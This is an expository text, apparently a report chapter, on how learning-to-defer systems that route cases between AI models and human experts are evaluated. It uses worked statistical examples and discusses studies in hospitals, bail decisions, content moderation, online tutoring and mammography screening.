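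Alves and colleagues based FiFAR's synthetic fraud analysts on general findings about human judgement rather than fitting them to real analysts' records, and they say that synthetic experts cannot replace real people. The fraud-detection company Feedzai has released OpenL2D, its code for generating such experts, alongside *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) simulates a later step, in which users with different levels of expertise accept or override AI advice. These users are also synthetic, so the benchmark can't show how often real people override advice.

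### Recorded people and fitted simulators

Larger records of real people working with AI now exist. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) contains assessments of 324 cases by 227 radiologists, whose information varied by condition. Microsoft's *Hybrid Hiring* contains 38,400 human judgements about real job candidates, and BenchCouncil describes a database of 7,500 diagnosis records from 14 medical centres.

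Replaying such records preserves people's real errors, including those they share with a model. But the records show only how people behaved in the original study. For their X-ray test, Gao and colleagues averaged the results of all radiologists who had read an image under the same condition, so the test estimates what a typical radiologist would contribute, whereas a hospital would have to consult whoever is on duty.

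A simulator fitted to records can also produce responses to situations missing from the records. For the test on paintings, Gao and colleagues fitted a model of human behaviour to data from real people who gave an answer, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. They trained and tested their system only on this model's output. Earlier work had found that the behavioural model matched people's average responses well. However, a simulator that matches people well on average can still be too optimistic about some actions, and a system that searches for the best action will tend to choose those.

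The house-price simulator predicts how far a person will revise an estimate, then adds a random error from a pool shared by all participants. A simulated person who ignores advice about one house is therefore no more likely than anyone else to ignore advice about the next one, unless the recorded details of the two cases are similar.

In both FiFAR and these fitted simulators, behaviour depends only on the current case and what the system shows. The simulated people don't tire, learn from mistakes or react to earlier overrides. A real junior doctor might take less care after noticing that the mediator catches most errors. Another might start proposing whatever the mediator seems likely to accept, which would make agreement between the junior and the model weaker evidence that both are right.

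Few studies compare simulated people with real ones on the same task. Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on both, and report that the results were more complicated with real users than in the simulations.

### Learning from past decisions

A hospital could avoid simulation by using its own records to estimate how a new mediator would have performed. But as with the mediator's selective feedback, the records often lack the correct answer for patients the senior doctor never saw. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

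In the worked example, the model is wrong on 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. Suppose an old policy handled 1,000 of these cases by choosing at random whether to trust the model or ask the expert. It asked with probability 20% on easy cases and 80% on hard ones, and only the cases where it asked have labels. The hospital wants to know how often it would have been wrong if it had always trusted the model.

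| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cases with labels | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Model wrong on labelled cases | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Weight of each labelled case | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | |
| Weighted errors | 50 | 250 | 300 |

The model was wrong on 210 of the 500 labelled cases, or 42%. This overstates its error rate because the old policy asked mostly about hard cases. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by weighting each labelled case by 1 divided by its chance of getting a label. Each labelled easy case then counts as five, and the estimate is 300 errors in 1,000 cases, which matches the true rate of 30%.

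The usual formula for the average cost of a new policy is

(1/n) Σ cᵢ · π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ),

where n is the number of records, cᵢ is the cost of the recorded action aᵢ on case xᵢ, and μ and π are the probabilities of that action under the old and new policies. This formula needs a known cost for every record with an action the new policy might take. The hospital doesn't know the cost of the cases where it trusted the model. The example works anyway because the expert's answer also reveals whether the model would have been right.

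Weighting fails if the old policy never sent easy cases to the expert. With no labels to weight, the model could be wrong on anywhere from none to all of the 500 easy cases, so its overall error rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. More records from the same policy would not narrow that range. The greedy rule and UMPIRE both leave such gaps because they don't randomize the action they choose for each patient. If a fixed threshold determines who sees the expert, researchers can compare patients just above and below it, but the result may not hold for patients far from the threshold.

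Random requests would fill the gaps, but a small number of them gives imprecise estimates. If the hospital asked about 1% of the easy cases at random, it would have about five labels, each with a weight of 100, and one more error among them would raise the estimated overall error rate by ten percentage points. Gao and colleagues prove that the number of records needed to learn a good policy can grow at least in proportion to 1/γ, where γ is the lowest probability with which the old policy took any action. Lowering γ from one in six to one in a hundred would multiply that minimum by about 17.

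Their house-price test shows how little evidence recorded responses can provide. Each participant in the original study had received one of six kinds of AI advice at random, so a record could show the result of a revision only if the policy chose the same kind of advice. Each matching record counted six times. The policy asked for a revision in 29 of 1,044 cases, and only five of those matched. Its average error was 10.6% on recorded responses and 10.5% in simulation, but this is weak evidence about the simulated people because the other 1,015 cases used estimates that were already known. When Gao and colleagues divided the participants differently, the policy's error on recorded responses was 13.9%, against 13.8% for the best single option. In a third division, the policy was clearly better again.

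Weighting also requires the records to include everything that affected both the old policy's choices and the outcomes. If a receptionist sent patients who seemed confused straight to the senior doctor and nobody recorded it, the labelled cases would be harder than the weights account for. Even complete records only describe how people reacted to the old mediator. A junior doctor used to one override a week might respond differently to ten a day, and the hospital could find that out only by trying the new mediator with real doctors.

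## What do tests on real people and real cases show?

A hospital testing a new mediator needs something to compare it with, usually its old way of working, and should assign the two at random. It can randomise patients, doctors or periods of time.

### What to randomise

If the hospital randomises patients, every doctor works with the mediator for some patients and without it for others, so differences in skill between doctors matter less. But a doctor who learns something from advice about one patient will use it on later patients, including those seen without the mediator. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 20% of patients before the trial and, during the trial, 12% of the patients they get advice about. If the advice also taught them something, their error rate on the other patients might fall to 16%. The trial would then show a benefit of 4 percentage points, although errors on the advised patients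 fell by 8 points. If the doctors instead became careless because they expected the mediator to catch their mistakes, errors on the other patients might rise to 24%, and the trial would show a benefit of 12 points.

This kind of carry-over is a realistic worry. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always saw the algorithm's estimates began to imitate them even in the first estimates they made alone.

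Randomising doctors avoids this problem, because each doctor works in one way throughout. But patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. With m patients per doctor and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of patients is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 40 doctors see 250 patients each and ρ is 0.02, the 10,000 patients provide only as much information as about 1,670 unrelated patients. The two groups of doctors may also share the same senior colleagues. If the new mediator sends the seniors fewer requests, they have more time for the other group's patients, which makes the old arrangement look better than it was.

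In a switchback design, the whole clinic switches between the two arrangements, for example week by week in random order, so everyone shares one queue under the same arrangement at any given time. A backlog from one week can still spill into the next, so researchers often leave out the first days of each period. That may be long enough to clear the queue, but doctors will still remember what they learned from the mediator. Twenty weeks also give only twenty periods to compare, however many patients come.

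A mediator that learns is also harder to test. If the mediators in both groups train on the same data, one that never explores benefits from labels the other obtained by exploring. If each trains only on its own group's data, learning takes up a larger share of its cases. In the earlier calculation for a single type of case, the mediator needed about 230 requests out of 10,000 cases to learn to trust the model. With 5,000 cases it would still need about 213, so the share of cases used for learning nearly doubles. A trial on half a clinic's patients can therefore make a learning mediator look worse than it would be across the whole clinic.

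### When an algorithm chooses its own data

Suppose a hint helps half the people who see it. An algorithm shows the hint to one person, then shows it to a second person with probability 90% if it helped the first and 10% if it didn't. Over many runs, the hint's observed success rate averages 40%, although the true rate is 50%. This happens because the algorithm usually stops after a failure, which leaves the observed rate at 0%, but usually collects another result after a success, which can lower the rate from 100%.

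This bias affects estimates for particular actions. It doesn't affect a comparison of the whole algorithm with a fixed policy, as long as the researchers assign people to the two groups with constant probabilities. But each decision in the algorithm's group depends on earlier results, so one trial is closer to a single draw than you would expect from the number of patients. In the first worked example, a mediator that decided after 100 requests made a lasting mistake about three times in a thousand, so a hospital that ran one trial would almost certainly not see this mistake.

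Inverse-probability weighting can remove the bias, but the probabilities change as the algorithm learns, so the system has to record them at every decision. If a person who didn't see the hint counts as zero, the weighted estimate over the two people averages 50%, the correct value. The estimate is noisy because a success after a bad start counts ten times. Weighting also requires the algorithm to randomise, which confidence-bound algorithms normally don't do.

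The hospital can also reserve a small random group, say 5% of cases, and choose the action for each at random. This group keeps providing data about actions the algorithm no longer picks, which helps if their effects change. With 10,000 cases and two actions, there would be about 250 reserved cases for each action. If error rates are around 20%, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 percentage points, so only a difference of about 7 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. The hospital can't randomise cases where one of the actions would be dangerous, so the group provides no evidence about them.

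Another source of false results is looking too often. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is for researchers who look once, at a time they fixed in advance. If they look ten times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. A confidence sequence avoids this. It gives an interval after every result, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. For the average of n independent results between 0 and 1, a simple version is

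average ± √(ln(2n(n + 1)/0.05) / (2n)).

This is Hoeffding's inequality with an allowed error of 0.05/(n(n + 1)) for the nth interval, and these errors add up to 0.05 over all n. After 1,000 results, the margin is 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 if researchers apply the same inequality only once. The wider margin lets researchers stop whenever they like. The guarantee covers every n at once, so it also holds when a learning algorithm determined n, provided the action's true success rate stays the same.

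### Random help for a million students

Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, avoided the bias by collecting all their data at random before learning from them. They worked with online science courses from the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit. Whenever a student got a question wrong, the system picked at random from options such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or no help, and let the student try again. After more than 23.8 million of these choices, the researchers worked out which option was best on average for each question and made it the fixed choice for that question.

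A live test in 2023 randomly assigned 166,000 practice sessions to either the fixed choices or random help. In biology, 68.3% of second attempts were correct with the fixed choices, compared with 58.5% with random help. Students reached the target of ten correct answers in 71.2% of sessions with the fixed choices and 67.6% with random help. Random help is a weak baseline, since it includes hints that have no effect. In recorded biology data, 61.5% of second attempts were correct under a policy that always showed a paragraph, compared with 67.3% under the learned choices on the same questions.

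The system chose the help and the student made the final decision on the answer, so nobody deferred to an expert. The study still bears on mediators because Schmucker and colleagues also asked whether the system should choose differently for different students. They used recorded data to test 7,458 forms of help, with information such as each student's ability and response time. Personalising the choice significantly improved second attempts for three of these forms and students' estimated ability for one, but it did not significantly improve the share of sessions that reached the target for any.

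The effects of help varied between students, but personalising it with a contextual policy is useful only if some students would do better with something different from the rest. If a hint raises strong students' success by 20 percentage points and weak students' by 5, everybody should get it.

Most of the questions tested recall, and with only a few hundred observations for each form of help, the study could easily have missed small gains. Doctors' needs may also vary more than those of students answering the same biology question. Even so, the result fits the Modiste study, where personalised support for written questions did no better on average than always showing the language model's answer. A hospital could reasonably start with one well-tested policy for everybody. Schmucker and colleagues plan to try algorithms that learn during use, but note that these can produce more false discoveries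 than ordinary randomised experiments.

### Learning live at Meta

In *Bandits for Online Calibration*, Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm that kept learning during use. It decides which posts on Meta's platforms human reviewers should look at first. Many separate models score each post for risks such as hate speech or nudity, but the same high score may mean much less from one model than from another. The algorithm learns from reviewed posts how severe a violation each model's scores tend to indicate. It adds a bonus to uncertain estimates and uses the highest result as the post's predicted severity.

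Feedback is selective, as in the clinic. The algorithm updates its estimates every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight. It ranks posts by combining severity with predicted future views, and favours those whose combined value is changing fastest.

The algorithm's constant updates let staff add new models quickly. For example, after the final of the European football championship, users posted racist comments made up of emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Meta's staff wrote a simple detector for these comments, and the algorithm learned from reviews how much weight to give it.

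In a test from 9 to 20 August 2021, reviewers handled about 964,000 posts ranked by the new algorithm and 1.18 million ranked by Meta's existing system. With the same reviewing capacity, the new algorithm raised Meta's measure of the value of reviews by 13%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be very small. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed 780,000 more hours of reviewing a year, or roughly 400 full-time jobs, to match the new one.

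It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning online, because the new system also replaced a single general model with a combination of many specialised ones, which might have helped even without any updates. Avadhanula and colleagues don't say whether they randomised posts, reviewers or something else, so carry-over is difficult to judge. The measure also covers only posts that went to reviewers, so it would not directly reveal a type of harmful post that the algorithm never sends for review. Lykouris and Weng found that optimistic learning missed harmful posts in this way in their simulation.

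Reviewers made the final decision on the posts they saw. Posts that no reviewer reached stayed up, so in practice the ranking determined the outcome for those. The study tested learning from selective feedback with professional reviewers, but the algorithm prioritized posts for review rather than choosing between a model's answer and a person's. The wildfire study was further from a live test of learning because its bandit algorithm ran only on recorded games.

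### Fixed scores in the courtroom

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) analyses a trial in which a judge decided whether to impose cash bail on defendants. The trial randomised whether the judge saw a defendant's risk score, which was calculated using a fixed rule.

Judging the judges is difficult because of selective labels. If a judge imposes bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done without it. Randomisation gets round part of this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, with these invented results:

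| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| No bail, defendant kept to the terms | 560 | 590 |
| No bail, defendant broke the terms | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Let N be the number in each group who would have kept to the terms without bail. Nobody knows N, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups on average. The judges imposed needless bail on N − 560 defendants without the score and N − 590 with it. Adding the defendants who broke the terms gives N − 420 errors without the score and N − 460 with it. The score therefore prevented 40 errors, whatever N is. The same subtraction doesn't work for an algorithm that decides alone, because it might release people on whom the judges in both groups imposed bail, and the data don't show how those people would have behaved. Researchers can then give only a range unless they make further assumptions.

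In the real trial, Ben-Michael and Imai found that the score did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, made the decisions less accurate. Judges who followed the score more often would therefore probably not have done better, though judges who could tell when it was right might have.

*Triage Score* (2026) makes the same comparison between judge alone, judge with score and score alone in a second randomised trial, in Utah. It adjusts for all the information judges had at the time, including the sworn statements that justified the arrests, so it is more plausible that the analysis covers whatever influenced the judges. Hospital records often fail to meet this condition. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers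 know little about how judges' responses vary.

### One radiologist or two

The largest trial with professionals used a very simple rule to divide up their work. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI support. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI system scored each image from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The rule did not adapt during the trial, and radiologists still read every image.

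The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Using this outcome largely solves the problem of selective feedback, because a missed cancer can be diagnosed later regardless of how many radiologists read the image. If a mediator were trained on such outcomes, some of its labels would not be available for up to two years.

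HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13, so the 12% in AusDoc's headline is weak evidence of a reduction. The trial did establish non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

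The reduction in work is much clearer. With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers at screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups and that ordinary screening found 73.8% of cancers. These figures imply that screening found about 262 cancers without AI support and 338 with it. Yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI support, so most of the additional 76 would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some might never have caused harm.

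The trial also can't show that the division of labour improved detection. The AI system marked suspicious areas on the images as well as scoring them, and the marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers. The reduction in reading, however, comes directly from sending most images to one radiologist.

### When the model is better than the person it consults

The expert a mediator consults can perform badly at the task, although most mediators assume the expert is skilled at it, as radiologists and judges are at theirs. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical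 emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80% right and physicians got 47%.

If a mediator handed all the complex cases to one of these physicians, 47 more patients in every 100 would get a wrong diagnosis. If the physician is right 36% of the time on any case and each consultation carries a penalty of 0.1, the mediator should defer only when the model's chance of being right is below 26%. Learning from the physician's answers would be even worse for a mediator like UMPIRE, because 64% of its new labels would be wrong.

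The physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally send such unusual cases to specialists. The cases were also simulations, so the physicians could not see or examine a patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, explains that the person or AI system asks questions and orders tests, and a language model responds with findings from the case file.

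Another study found a smaller gap on actual emergency cases from a Boston hospital. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). A model that is better on average can still benefit from deferring to physicians if they are right where it is wrong. If the two make errors independently, physicians would be right in 55% of the cases the model gets wrong, and a perfect mediator would reach 85%. The same calculation gives 89% on Microsoft's complex cases. If physicians were right only where the model was also right, deferring to them could not improve on the model's accuracy in either set of cases. A real mediator would do worse than a perfect one because it has to guess which cases to defer.

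Deferral can also provide information that the model lacks. Suppose the model gives one diagnosis a probability of 60% and another 40%, and a physical sign appears in 90% of patients with the first disease and 10% of those with the second. If a clinician checks for the sign and reports the result, the model's chance of being right rises from 60% to 90%, even if the clinician would often misdiagnose the patient without the model. With a loss of 1 per error, the check reduces expected loss by 0.3, so it is worthwhile if consulting the clinician adds less than that. The mediator should then ask the clinician whether the sign is present and leave the diagnosis to the model.

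A hospital may also want somebody to answer for a decision, explain it to the patient and hear objections. It can defer to a person for these reasons even when accuracy suffers, but it should weigh the additional errors against these benefits. Making a person responsible also does little to prevent errors if they can't judge the case. A doctor who approves diagnoses they could rarely have reached alone will struggle to notice a wrong one.

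People can still check whether the model is getting worse, although a less accurate checker needs many more cases. Suppose an update lowers the model's accuracy from 83% to 70%. If specialists or later outcomes provide the correct diagnosis, the drop exceeds two standard errors after about 33 cases. If the checker is a physician who is right 36% of the time, the hospital can measure only how often the physician and the model agree. Assuming their errors are independent and they rarely make the same mistake, agreement falls from 30% to 25%, and the hospital needs about 380 cases to detect the change. The hospital should choose those cases at random, because a mediator that refers only uncertain cases would miss the model's confident errors.

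Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The study will test the system's accuracy outside a simulation. But the physicians will make their assessments independently, so the comparison won't show whether they decide better with the system's advice, or when the system should request physicians' input.
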